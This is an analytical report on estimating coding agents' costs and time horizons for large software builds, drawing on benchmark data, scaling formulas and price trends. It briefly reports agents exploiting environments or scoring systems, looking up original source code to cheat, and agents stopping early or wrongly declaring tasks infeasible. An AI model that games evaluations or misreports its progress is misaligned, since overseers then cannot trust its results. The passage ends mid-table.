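Later ProgramBench scores have not settled the question. Chen and colleagues report that even GPT-5.5 fully solved fewer than 1% of the programs, meaning at most one. In the study of sub-agents, none of the three agents solved any of the 50 programs sampled, but they had only 40 minutes for each. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, passed 1.8% of the tests, a score so low that it probably reflects unfinished work more than the model's limits. Codex, which usually finished early, passed 53.5%.

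### SWE-Marathon

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs, and no combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. Counting cached tokens, the average run used 27.2 million tokens and the largest used 877 million, 32 times as many. At the Pegatron developer's average price, the average run would cost about $16 and the largest about $500.

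The tasks vary enough in size to study scaling, but they have little in common. They include building a C compiler, cloning the workplace chat program Slack, fine-tuning a language model and rearranging a small piece of code until it runs in fewer than 1,250 processor cycles. The last task could take a great deal of work and produce very few lines of code.

Even the closest pair of tasks is poorly matched. One is to translate a 4,000-line web application from Ruby to Rust, and the other a 70,000-line graph-drawing tool from Java to Rust. The original programs differ in length by a factor of 17.5, but also in source language and purpose. The graph tool has to pass about 560 tests that compare its output byte by byte, while the web application has to pass 22 checks on 2,000 recorded exchanges. Any of these differences could account for a difference in cost.

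The time limits probably became tighter relative to the work as tasks grew. They ranged from 2 to 10 hours, a factor of five, while the estimates of expert time ranged over a factor of ten. If the longest tasks had the longest limits, agents had one hour for every 20 expert hours on the shortest tasks and one for every 40 on the longest. This would lower success on large tasks and stop more of those runs before their full cost could be measured.

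Many agents also stopped before the deadline. Desai and colleagues attribute many failures to agents checking poorly, stopping too early or declaring a task infeasible. A large task that agents abandon early can cost less on average than a smaller one they finish.

Cheating can also make a large program look cheap to build. In 13.8% of runs, agents tried to exploit the environment or the scoring system. Fourteen of the 20 tasks allowed internet access, which could let an agent find the original code. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access on ProgramBench, a panel of AI judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are uncertain. A cost estimate should exclude runs like these, because copying a program costs much less than building one.

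### LoopsBench

*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) more closely resembles the way a large project grows. Its 112 tasks come from university programming courses, sequences of changes to open-source projects, and series of research papers that build on each other. Tasks average about 47 separately testable units, some of which depend on others. A unit's tests count only once every unit it depends on works. Tests for finished units continue to count, so an agent loses credit if its later work breaks those units.

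The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, completed 17% of the tasks. When an outer loop let the agent continue with unfinished work, it completed 25%, or 28 tasks instead of 19. Every other combination that solved any tasks also solved more with the outer loop. Some of the apparent limit on project size therefore comes from agents stopping too soon. Having them continue uses extra tokens, which are not included in the record of the first attempt.

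The harness made an even larger difference. With GPT-5.4 and the outer loop, Codex completed 18.8% of the tasks, while mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness, completed 7.1%. ProgramBench used mini-SWE-agent, so its scores might have been higher with a more elaborate harness. But MirrorCode also used a simple harness, which suggests that one can work when the agent gets enough feedback.

According to the sub-agent study by Li and colleagues, one pass through LoopsBench can cost $11,354, or about $101 per task. If the best combination cost the same, each completed task would have cost about $405. Runs with the outer loop may well have cost more.

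These costs are weak evidence of how cost grows with size, because the benchmark excludes small projects. It includes only tasks that originally spanned at least two and a half months and met a minimum solution size. Longer tasks can also have longer chains of dependent units, in which a single early failure prevents many later units from counting. The score can therefore fall sharply with size even if the agent could have built most of those units correctly.

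Comparing LoopsBench with benchmarks of smaller programs would widen the range of project sizes, but published figures for those sizes differ. LoopsBench lists 37,296 lines for its own reference solutions, while the sub-agent study gives 26,800. LoopsBench also lists 2,104 lines for ProgramBench, whose own paper reports that the median original program has 8,635. Depending on the figures used, LoopsBench tasks would be anywhere from 3 to 18 times as large as ProgramBench tasks, so the same difference in cost would give very different exponents.

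### Larger tasks can separate agents that looked similar

Results on smaller tasks can also hide differences between agents. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a new version of a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. The tasks are changes to existing codebases. The reference solutions have 89% more lines and touch 67% more files than those in version 1.1, and the codebases are 25% larger.

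| Model | Score on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |

The six models scored within eight points of each other on the older version and were spread across 22 points on the new one. SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Cognition also made the grading stricter and added new kinds of task, so the larger changes can't account for all of the difference. Still, two agents that perform almost equally well on small tasks may differ greatly on larger ones, so a customer who picks an agent based on a small project could pick the wrong one for a larger project.

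## Estimating a tenfold larger project from a small one

Suppose a company paid $250 for a pilot, a finished program of 10,000 lines, and now wants a program with ten times the required behaviour. That price is realistic, since Opus 4.7's nearly perfect version of `gotree` cost $251. To keep the arithmetic simple, the pilot's reference size is also 10,000 lines and the larger program's is 100,000. The agent, harness, average price per token and standard of completeness stay the same for now.

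### Six forecasts from one pilot

With a as the exponent for code volume and b as the exponent for tokens per line, the forecast is

cost = $250 × 10^(a(1 + b))

| | b = 0 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $7,900 |
| a = 1.3 | $5,000 | $12,200 | $22,300 |

If a = 1.3 and b = 0.3, the agent writes 10^1.3 = 20 times as many lines as in the pilot, or about 200,000. Each line takes 20^0.3 = 2.5 times as many tokens, so total token use is 49 times the pilot's and the project costs $12,200. The highest forecast in the table is about nine times the lowest, although none of the exponents looks extreme.

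The figures in the table also apply only if the first attempt succeeds. If half the attempts at the larger program succeed, and failures cost as much as successes, every figure doubles.

Some measurements support each value of a. The ten Wisconsin utilities gave 1.34, or 1.10 without the two small programs whose line counts are doubtful, and 1.10 is statistically compatible with 1. But the largest original program in that study had under 18,000 lines, so using either value at 100,000 lines is an extrapolation.

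The evidence for b is weaker. Studies of single tasks suggest a value of 0 to 0.2 for reading and searching. The values 0.3 and 0.5 are assumptions that include an allowance for checking and repair, which nobody has measured across complete programs of different sizes.

The audits of `make` and `ptx` give a rough idea of how much to add. By the earlier estimate, auditing `make` took about 60 times as much reading for nine times as much code, which is an exponent of about 1.86. If auditing made up a fifth of the pilot's cost and everything else grew in proportion to size, the larger program would cost

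(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 72) = 22 times as much

This corresponds to b = 0.35. If auditing made up half of the pilot's cost, b would be about 0.6. The estimate for `make` is rough, so these figures show only that 0.3 and 0.5 are plausible.

With a = 1.1 and b = 0.2, the forecast is $5,200. About $5,000 is probably a sensible central estimate, as long as the company treats it as very uncertain.

### Why two past projects cannot fix the exponent

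A company with two finished projects can calculate an exponent from its own records. Suppose this company had earlier built a program one-sixth the pilot's size for $25. The pilot cost ten times as much, so the exponent is ln(10)/ln(6) = 1.29, and the forecast for the larger program is $4,800.

Now suppose that the cost ratio of ten could be wrong by a factor of r in either direction. Multiplying the ratio by r adds ln(r) to its logarithm. If the two sizes differ by a factor of k, the exponent is therefore uncertain by

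ln(r) / ln(k)

With r = 3 and k = 6, the exponent could be off by 0.61 in either direction. It could therefore be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.90, and the forecast could be from $1,200 to $20,000. The data from the two projects hardly narrow the range in the table of assumed exponents.

The next table shows how the error depends on the difference in size, with r still equal to 3.

| Size ratio of the two projects | Error in the exponent | Error after a tenfold extrapolation |
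|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±1.58 | 38 times |
| 6 | ±0.61 | 4 times |
| 10 | ±0.48 | 3 times |
| 100 | ±0.24 | 1.7 times |

An estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of three. Two runs of the same task often differ by a factor of two, and including cache reads in the token count probably raises the C compiler's total by a factor of five or more. The error grows further if one project was left less complete than the other.

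The formula covers only the error in the exponent. If the pilot's cost was unusually low, the forecast starts from too low a figure and uses too low an exponent. In the example, a threefold error in the pilot's cost would change the forecast by a factor of 12, while the same error in the earlier project's cost would change it by a factor of four.

### The range around a fitted line

With three or more projects, a company can fit a line to the logarithms of size and cost and calculate a prediction interval. This is a range that should contain the cost of one new project with a stated probability, usually 95%. If x₀ is the logarithm of the new project's size and ŷ is the fitted value there, the interval is

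ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

Here n is the number of past projects, x̄ is the average logarithm of their sizes, and s is the typical distance of a project from the line. The multiplier t is large when n is small.

The 1 under the square root represents the new project's own variation, which would remain even if the line were known exactly. The 1/n is the uncertainty in the height of the line. The remaining term is the uncertainty in its slope, and it grows with the square of the new project's distance from the average size. A small error in slope moves the line only slightly near the middle of the data but a long way far outside it.

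The Wisconsin line counts show the effect with real data. For that fit, s is 0.238 and t is 2.306. Near the average size of about 4,800 lines, the 95% interval extends a factor of 3.8 above and below the fitted value. For an original of 100,000 lines, the factor is 6.3, and the fit predicts 183,000 agent-written lines, with an interval from 29,000 to 1.15 million. At the pilot's 2.5 cents per line, a project in that range would cost between $730 and $29,000, even if tokens per line did not rise.

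This interval is probably still too narrow. It assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, but repair costs, for example, could start to rise faster. It also assumes that large projects vary only as much as small ones on the logarithmic scale. Bai and colleagues found that problems that used many tokens also varied more between runs. If the variation grows faster than the cost, the formula will understate the uncertainty for a large program.

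Nobody appears to have published a method for predicting agents' costs and tested it on larger projects. Bai and colleagues tested forecasts made by agents, but only for single repairs. ReCodeAgent's results do not fit the claim that users could predict its cost from project size. A company could calibrate a formula like COCOMO on agent projects, but it would first need a collection of finished projects.

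Expert judgement is a poor substitute for such records. In Bai and colleagues' data, 11.1% of the problems that experts expected to take a developer more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem they expected to take under 15 minutes.

### Pilots that narrow the range

Running the same pilot again is the simplest improvement. Averaging four runs halves the effect of run-to-run variation. This gives the company a better idea of whether $250 was typical, but not of how cost grows with size.

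The company needs pilots of different sizes for that. Suppose it builds cut-down versions of the planned program at three sizes, with two runs at each. The next table compares two choices of sizes, showing the factor by which the 95% interval extends above and below the forecast. The calculation assumes a scatter of 0.15 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, roughly the variation between runs.

| Size to forecast | Versions of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 lines | Versions of 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 lines |
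|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 30,000 lines | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 lines | 10.1 | 3.6 |

The narrow spread of sizes gives an interval from about $500 to $51,000 around a central forecast of $5,000. The same number of runs over the wide spread gives $1,400 to $18,000. Both intervals are too narrow, because two runs of the same version share anything unusual about that version.

If cost grows with an overall exponent of 1.3, the six smaller runs cost about $790. The six more widely spread runs give better information but cost about $2,600, half the expected cost of the full program. The company may recover some of that cost by keeping the 30,000-line version and extending it. If an extra overrun of $10,000 would not change its decision to build the program, it can skip most of the pilot runs.

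An intermediate version can also reveal costs that don't arise in smaller ones. For example, if the harness shortens the history at 200,000 tokens, the agent can keep all of a 10,000-line version in context, but not all of a 30,000-line one.

Two pilots of the same length can differ greatly in how well they represent the larger program. If the company wants a database, a complete query parser of 10,000 lines would test how the agent writes one self-contained part. A small database with a parser, storage and a few query operations would also test whether those parts work together, which is where many SpecBench programs failed. The small database is the better pilot, especially if its tests combine several operations in one query.

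The company should also use the same definition of "finished" for the small and large projects. In *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of research on coding agents, Bhati (2026) proposes counting a change as output only after it passes the required review, testing, security and deployment checks. Bhati has not tested the proposal, but it would prevent a forecast from comparing a rough pilot with a releasable product.

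Those checks may cost more than the model. Bhati cites Google's finding that a developer spends about 60 minutes actively guiding an average change of their own through review. If the pilot consisted of ten such changes and a developer's time cost $75 an hour, review would add $750 to the $250 spent on the model. Review needs a separate forecast because people's time and token use may grow at different rates as the project gets larger.

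### Cost per newly passed test

Once the larger build has started, its own progress becomes better evidence than the pilot alone. In a July note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) describes an agent by a function s(x), the score it reaches after spending x. The inverse function gives the spending needed to reach a given score. Comparing this spending for the pilot and the larger build at the same score shows early on how cost is scaling.

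The scores should come from held-out tests, which the company runs at intervals without giving the agent the results. In the following invented example, the pilot has 500 such tests and the larger program has 5,000.

| Held-out tests passed | Pilot: total spent | Pilot: cost per new test | Larger: total spent | Larger: cost per new test | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 | $0.20 | $750 | $0.30 | 15 |
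| 74% | $100 | $0.42 | $2,000 | $1.04 | 20 |
| 88% | $150 | $0.71 | $4,200 | $3.14 | 28 |
| 96% | $200 | $1.25 | | | |
| 100% | $250 | $2.50 | | | |

At 74%, the larger build had cost 20 times as much as the pilot at the same stage, which agrees with the original forecast of $5,000. At 88%, the ratio has risen to 28. If the ratio stays at 28, the whole build would cost $7,000.

Forecasting from the cost of each newly passed test gives a higher figure. Between pass rates of 74% and 88%, each newly passed test cost 4.4 times as much in the larger build as in the pilot. The pilot's last 60 tests cost $100, or $1.67 each. At 4.4 times that price, the larger program's last 600 tests would cost $4,400, bringing the total to $8,600. The increase is hard to see in total spending at first because the total includes the cheap early tests.

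The method needs tests that cover both programs equally well. If the larger program has ten times the behaviour but only twice as many tests, a pass rate of 88% may mean that a much smaller share of the work is complete than the same rate would for the smaller program. Progress can also be uneven. An agent may spend $500 on a shared component without passing any new tests, then pass hundreds once it works.

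### When to stop

An agent may stop too early or keep spending on a task it can't finish, so its own decision to stop is unreliable. Bhati asks when another attempt stops being worth its cost, and a simple expected-value calculation gives a starting point. Continue if

p × V > Δ

where Δ is the additional spending, p is the chance that it finishes the program and V is the value of having a finished program instead of the current one.

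In the example, finishing should cost another $4,400. If the finished program is worth $12,000 more to the company than the unfinished one, continuing is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 37%. The calculation leaves out the $4,200 already spent because stopping won't recover it.

The company can't know p precisely, so it is safer to approve the money in stages. Suppose the next $1,000 produces only 50 newly passed tests. At that rate of $20 per test, the remaining 550 would cost $11,000, nearly the full value of finishing. Unless someone can identify a single fault that is making many tests fail, the company should stop, or change the design or the agent before spending more.

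Repeated work on the same files is a less reliable reason to stop a run, because it is also common in successful runs. Bai and colleagues found that, on problems all eight models solved, around half of the less efficient models' file views and edits were repeats.

Setting the stopping rule before the build begins makes it harder to keep justifying one more attempt. The company should also keep some held-out tests unused until the end. If it repeatedly uses the same tests to choose which version to continue, it may pick one that does well on them by chance. When a run stops early, the company should record its cost as a lower bound on the cost of a finished program.

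### Whether a completed task is getting cheaper

If the company waits a year between the pilot and the larger build, prices may change too. A newer model may cost less per token but use so many more tokens that a completed task costs more. Recent studies disagree on whether the price of a completed task is falling.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running models on benchmarks by multiplying token counts by prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Using only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score, they estimated that the cost of achieving a given score on science and mathematics questions fell by a factor of about 5 to 12 a year.

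For SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs that Bai and colleagues also used, the central estimate was that the cost fell by a factor of 4.7. That estimate came from only 13 data points, and its 90% interval ran from 0.68 (a rise in cost) to 32. For the larger program, the central estimate would reduce a central forecast of $5,000 to $1,100, but the interval would allow anything from $160 to $7,400.

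*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) does not establish that the price of a completed task has fallen. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). The main estimate for completed tasks was a fall of 38% a year, but the interval ran from a 77% fall to an 86% rise. Two other estimates showed rising prices, but their intervals also included no change. The revised paper withdraws the first version's per-task result.

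The main weakness of Zhu's per-task estimates is that the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months, so the estimates can't show whether a model's token use changed. Gundlach and colleagues had token counts for each benchmark run, but very few for software. For coding, the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because neither rules out a constant price per completed task.

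*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, estimates a faster decline, of about 13-fold a year since 2023, in the cost of a fixed level of performance. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the estimate counts the tokens each model used but assumes that the customer always switches to the cheapest suitable model. Its five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the estimate is weak evidence for the cost of a 100,000-line program.

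The price decline also slows as a capability gets older, from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it to 32% a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The savings from waiting would therefore depend on how new the required capability is.

The company's savings also depend on whether it changes models. Zhu found that the posted prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year, and that nearly all of the larger decline came from new models offering more capability at similar prices. A company that keeps the pilot's model should expect prices to fall little. One that always moves to the best available model could pay more, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

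These price series are also a poor guide to what coding agents cost. Zhu calculates the price per token by assuming three input tokens for every output token and no caching, but cache reads made up 99% of the Pegatron developer's tokens. A change in the price of cache reads could therefore change the company's bill substantially without affecting Zhu's index.

Price changes can alter the scaling exponent too. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that changing the ratio of input to output prices can change which of two tasks is cheaper. Suppose input accounts for $150 of the pilot's $250 cost and $3,000 of a larger program's $4,000. The larger program costs 16 times as much. If the provider halves its input prices, the costs fall to $175 and $2,500, and the larger program costs about 14 times as much. To separate the effect of size from that of price changes,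 the company can record each type of token separately and price both projects from the same list.

If the company switches models, rerunning the pilot gives better evidence than any general price index. If the new model finishes the pilot for $100, the same twentyfold increase lowers the forecast for the larger program from $5,000 to $2,000. But costs may scale differently with the new model, so the company should also repeat an intermediate version if the difference would affect its decision.

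## What the uncertainty does to forecasts of agents on long tasks

Forecasters use large builds as evidence of how long a task agents can complete. They estimate how long a person would have needed to write the same program and treat that time as the length of the task. They then compare it with the trend in agents' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Each step adds error, and some of these errors are larger than those in the cost estimates.

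### From lines to human working time

Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild `gotree`, the 16,000-line toolkit that Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost perfectly for $251. In 40-hour weeks, that is 80 to 680 hours. Forecasters usually measure progress in doublings of the time horizon, and the two ends of this range are

log₂(680 / 80) = log₂(8.5) = 3.1

doublings apart. In a January update of its estimates, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Choosing one end of the range for `gotree` instead of the other therefore moves a forecast by 9 to 20 months, before any extrapolation to larger programs.

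Tom Adamczewski, who develops MirrorCode, says in an Epoch AI podcast that the benchmark's human times are guesses, so the range is not a measurement. For another program of about 16,000 lines, which converts Markdown text to web pages, he guesses "multiple weeks" and calls that guess extremely speculative.

Dividing the line count by a daily rate also gives an estimate of human time. The table applies four rates to a program of 100,000 lines, the reported length of Anthropic's C compiler. The `gotree` rows assume that time grows in proportion to length. The other rows use the COCOMO II formula, with 152 working hours (19 days) in a person-month.

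| Source of the rate | Lines per person per day | Hours for 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| `gotree` in 2 weeks | 1,600 | 500 |
| `gotree` in 17 weeks | 188 | 4,250 |
| COCOMO II, best ratings | 27 | 29,500 |
| COCOMO II, worst ratings | 6 | 126,500 |

The highest figure is 253 times the lowest, or about eight doublings. Much of the gap comes from what the person has to do besides writing code. COCOMO II's effort estimates include design, integration and management, whereas an engineer rebuilding `gotree` would have a finished program to copy. The `gotree` rates are probably more accurate for a C compiler, which has a similarly exact target. The COCOMO II rates are safer for a product whose customers are still working out what they want.

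We can compare porting Bun with writing it in the first place. Sumner estimated that a human team would need a year to port it, or roughly 2,300 of the original lines per working day for the whole team. Bun's developers had spent about five years on the original, at under 500 surviving lines a day. The team's size probably changed over those years, and they also wrote code they later deleted. Even so, the same program counts as a one-year or five-year task depending on whether someone has already decided what it should do.

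### From working time to task length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent works. We therefore can't infer Opus 4.7's horizon from the 14 hours it spent on `gotree`.

Working time equals task length only if people can't split the work. In METR's example, solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

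A large build contains both kinds of work. The agents that built the C compiler could divide most of its failing tests among themselves, like METR's mathematics problems. They struggled most with compiling the Linux kernel and making the late repairs, which were long work in METR's sense. The compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions, so if it was worth 4,250 hours of human work, the average session did about two hours' worth. Counting the compiler as a single 4,250-hour task therefore overstates what the agents showed they could do, but counting it as 2,000 two-hour tasks understates it, because they also had to make 100,000 lines work together.

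According to AI Productivity, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, says a month-long software project usually consists of dozens of smaller tasks that can run in parallel. If so, agents could finish month-long projects well before their time horizon reaches a month, as long as the work is divided well.

The horizon also depends on which people the agent is compared with. METR's times come from skilled professionals who are new to the task, like a freelancer or a new employee. A specialist who knows the codebase can be much faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites estimates of up to ten times, or 3.3 doublings. Sumner's estimate for Bun may well assume developers who already knew the program, in which case it isn't directly comparable with METR's times.

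Finally, a horizon describes a success rate, which a single finished build can't establish. If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, its true chance of success could still be as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Where the time horizon stops being reliable

METR runs each agent six times on every task in a suite of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time:

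ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

The curve describes an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So an individual program whose estimated length matches the horizon doesn't necessarily have even odds of success.

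METR's suite has few tasks as long as the large builds. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of those; the rest are estimates. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the suite "nearly saturated". At 80 to 680 hours, `gotree` is 5 to 42 times as long as that limit. Horizon estimates are imprecise even at shorter lengths. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

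Errors in the human completion times add to this uncertainty. METR normally averages only the successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that the reanalysis did not test.

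Multiplying the time a task takes a human by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside this range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. We don't know whether the steady rise continues for tasks that take weeks.

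Cheating can affect the result more than any of these. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

The next table converts these uncertainties into calendar time. It assumes that horizons double every four months, which is close to METR's estimate of a 131-day doubling time since 2023.

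| Source of uncertainty | Highest ÷ lowest | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic error in METR's human times | 5.3 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Epoch AI's range for `gotree` | 8.5 | 3.1 | 12 |
| Scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating | 25 | 4.6 | 18 |
| Daily rate for a 100,000-line program | 253 | 8.0 | 32 |

The largest error in task length would move the forecast date by less than three years under fast exponential growth, but by nearly five years with a doubling time of seven months. Forecasters therefore need an accurate growth rate even more than an accurate length for any particular build.

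Cotra's forecasts show how quickly such estimates can go out of date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she recalls predicting early in 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although she doesn't take that number literally. According to AI Productivity, she now expects horizons above 100 hours by the end of the year and thinks the concept "starts to break down" at that length.

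Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for METR in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update to its measurements adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

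### Whether fully tested projects represent other work

Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to codebases the models have never seen. Adamczewski limits his claims to very precisely specified tasks. He argues that an agent that knows exactly what output each input should produce can track its own progress and keep working for many times the length of its context window.

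METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic.

Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to score them, and that companies' records of real work show much shorter horizons. At an 80% success rate, he estimates a horizon of about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is growing.

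The underlying data give some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed research tasks on their own in March and October 2026. The horizons below come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those success rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
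|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents got much better at tasks they had usually failed, but the fit suggests they became only slightly more reliable on short ones. How much progress a forecaster sees therefore depends on which horizon they use. The 80% values are weak evidence, because they come from extrapolating two points to tasks far shorter than two hours. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an adjustment.

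Extended to longer tasks, the October curve gives agents about a 9% chance of completing an 80-hour task and a 2% chance of completing a 680-hour one. Opus 4.7's near-perfect version of `gotree` suggests that the odds are far better when the task comes with a complete specification and tests. Success also varied with the type of work at OpenAI, where agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Large builds are therefore good evidence about ports, reimplementations and other work with an exact standard of success, but much weaker evidence about software whose purpose is still unclear.

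### Whether published builds are selected successes

Companies choose which projects to announce. If ten teams each attempt a large build with a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Readers who hear only about the successes may conclude that agents can usually do such work.

A published success still proves that the result is possible, which is enough for some forecasts. Someone worried about what the best-funded group could do with many attempts may care little about the failure rate. But a customer with money for only one attempt needs to know that rate, and so does anyone placing the build on METR's curve.

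Benchmarks reduce the problem because they count failures too, but their best results can still mislead readers. MirrorCode's count of 17 programs with a perfect run is based on the best of several attempts, so Opus 4.7's overall score of 56% is a better guide to how a single attempt will go. `gotree`, which Epoch AI uses as its main example, is one of the model's best results.

MirrorCode's choice of programs probably didn't bias the benchmark towards easy ones. Adamczewski set out to make a very hard benchmark, and found that models had already mastered many of the tasks he created early in the project.

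### Whether failure means inability or too little money

An agent that fails within a fixed token budget might have succeeded with a larger one. When Adamczewski recorded the podcast, the best models could not complete MirrorCode's hardest tasks with hundreds of millions to a billion tokens. His best guess was that with more tokens they could complete everything up to about 100,000 lines, though he was very uncertain.

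He is also unsure whether Carlini stopped work on the C compiler because the agents were stagnating or because Carlini did not want to spend more than $20,000. If the agents were stagnating, more money probably would not have helped much.

Data from other benchmarks suggest that extra spending eventually stops helping. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, although on most benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off.

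This finding may not apply directly to large builds, for two reasons. He mostly compared different models, so weak models that use many tokens could create an apparent plateau. His benchmarks also consist largely of short-answer questions, where extra time helps an agent less than when it is building a program with thousands of tests.

Running the same agent on the same program with several budgets would show whether a larger budget prevents failures. If doubling the budget still produces many more finished programs, the lower budget was partly responsible for the failures, and a forecaster should treat the measured horizon as a lower bound. If the success rate stays the same, the agent needs a better model or harness. Neither explanation fits agents that stop with most of their budget unspent, as they did on ProgramBench. Those cases show only that something has to keep the agents working.

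### Whether success at more than a human's cost should count

At $75 an hour, 80 to 680 hours of human work on `gotree` would cost $6,000 to $51,000, which is 24 to 200 times what Opus 4.7 cost. For larger programs, it could be less clear which is cheaper if agents' costs grow faster than people's.

Forecasts of when agents will replace programmers on the largest projects depend heavily on the scaling exponent. If human cost grows with an exponent of 1.1, as COCOMO II predicts for an average project, and the agent's cost grows with an exponent of 2, the agent's advantage shrinks by a factor of 10^0.9, or about 8, for every tenfold increase in size. It disappears at about 540,000 lines if the human time for `gotree` was two weeks, and at about 5.9 million if it was 17 weeks. If the agent's exponent were 1.3 instead, the advantage would last well beyond the size of any existing program.

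Forecasts of capability can reasonably count expensive successes. An AI company or a government might pay more than a human's cost to get a result in days instead of years. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, four times what a $75-an-hour developer would cost for eight hours. (OpenAI runs its own models, so its actual costs are probably lower.)

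Forecasts of employment should consider an agent's cost as well as its ability, because most employers won't replace a person with something more expensive. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, includes speed and cost in its definition of a "superhuman coder". An agent could therefore finish a year-long project and still not meet that definition because it was too slow or too expensive.

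### When a project ten times larger becomes affordable

Suppose that a customer can just afford a program of a certain size. A program ten times larger costs 10^e times as much, where e is the scaling exponent for money, so the customer has to wait until the cost of a fixed piece of work falls by that factor. If this cost falls by a factor of f every year, the wait in years is

e × ln(10) / ln(f)

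If we assume that costs halve every year, it will take 3.3 years with an exponent of 1, or 6.6 years with an exponent of 2, for a project ten times larger to cost what the small one costs now. The table also includes two published estimates of the rate, neither from large builds.

| Yearly fall in cost | e = 1 | e = 1.3 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
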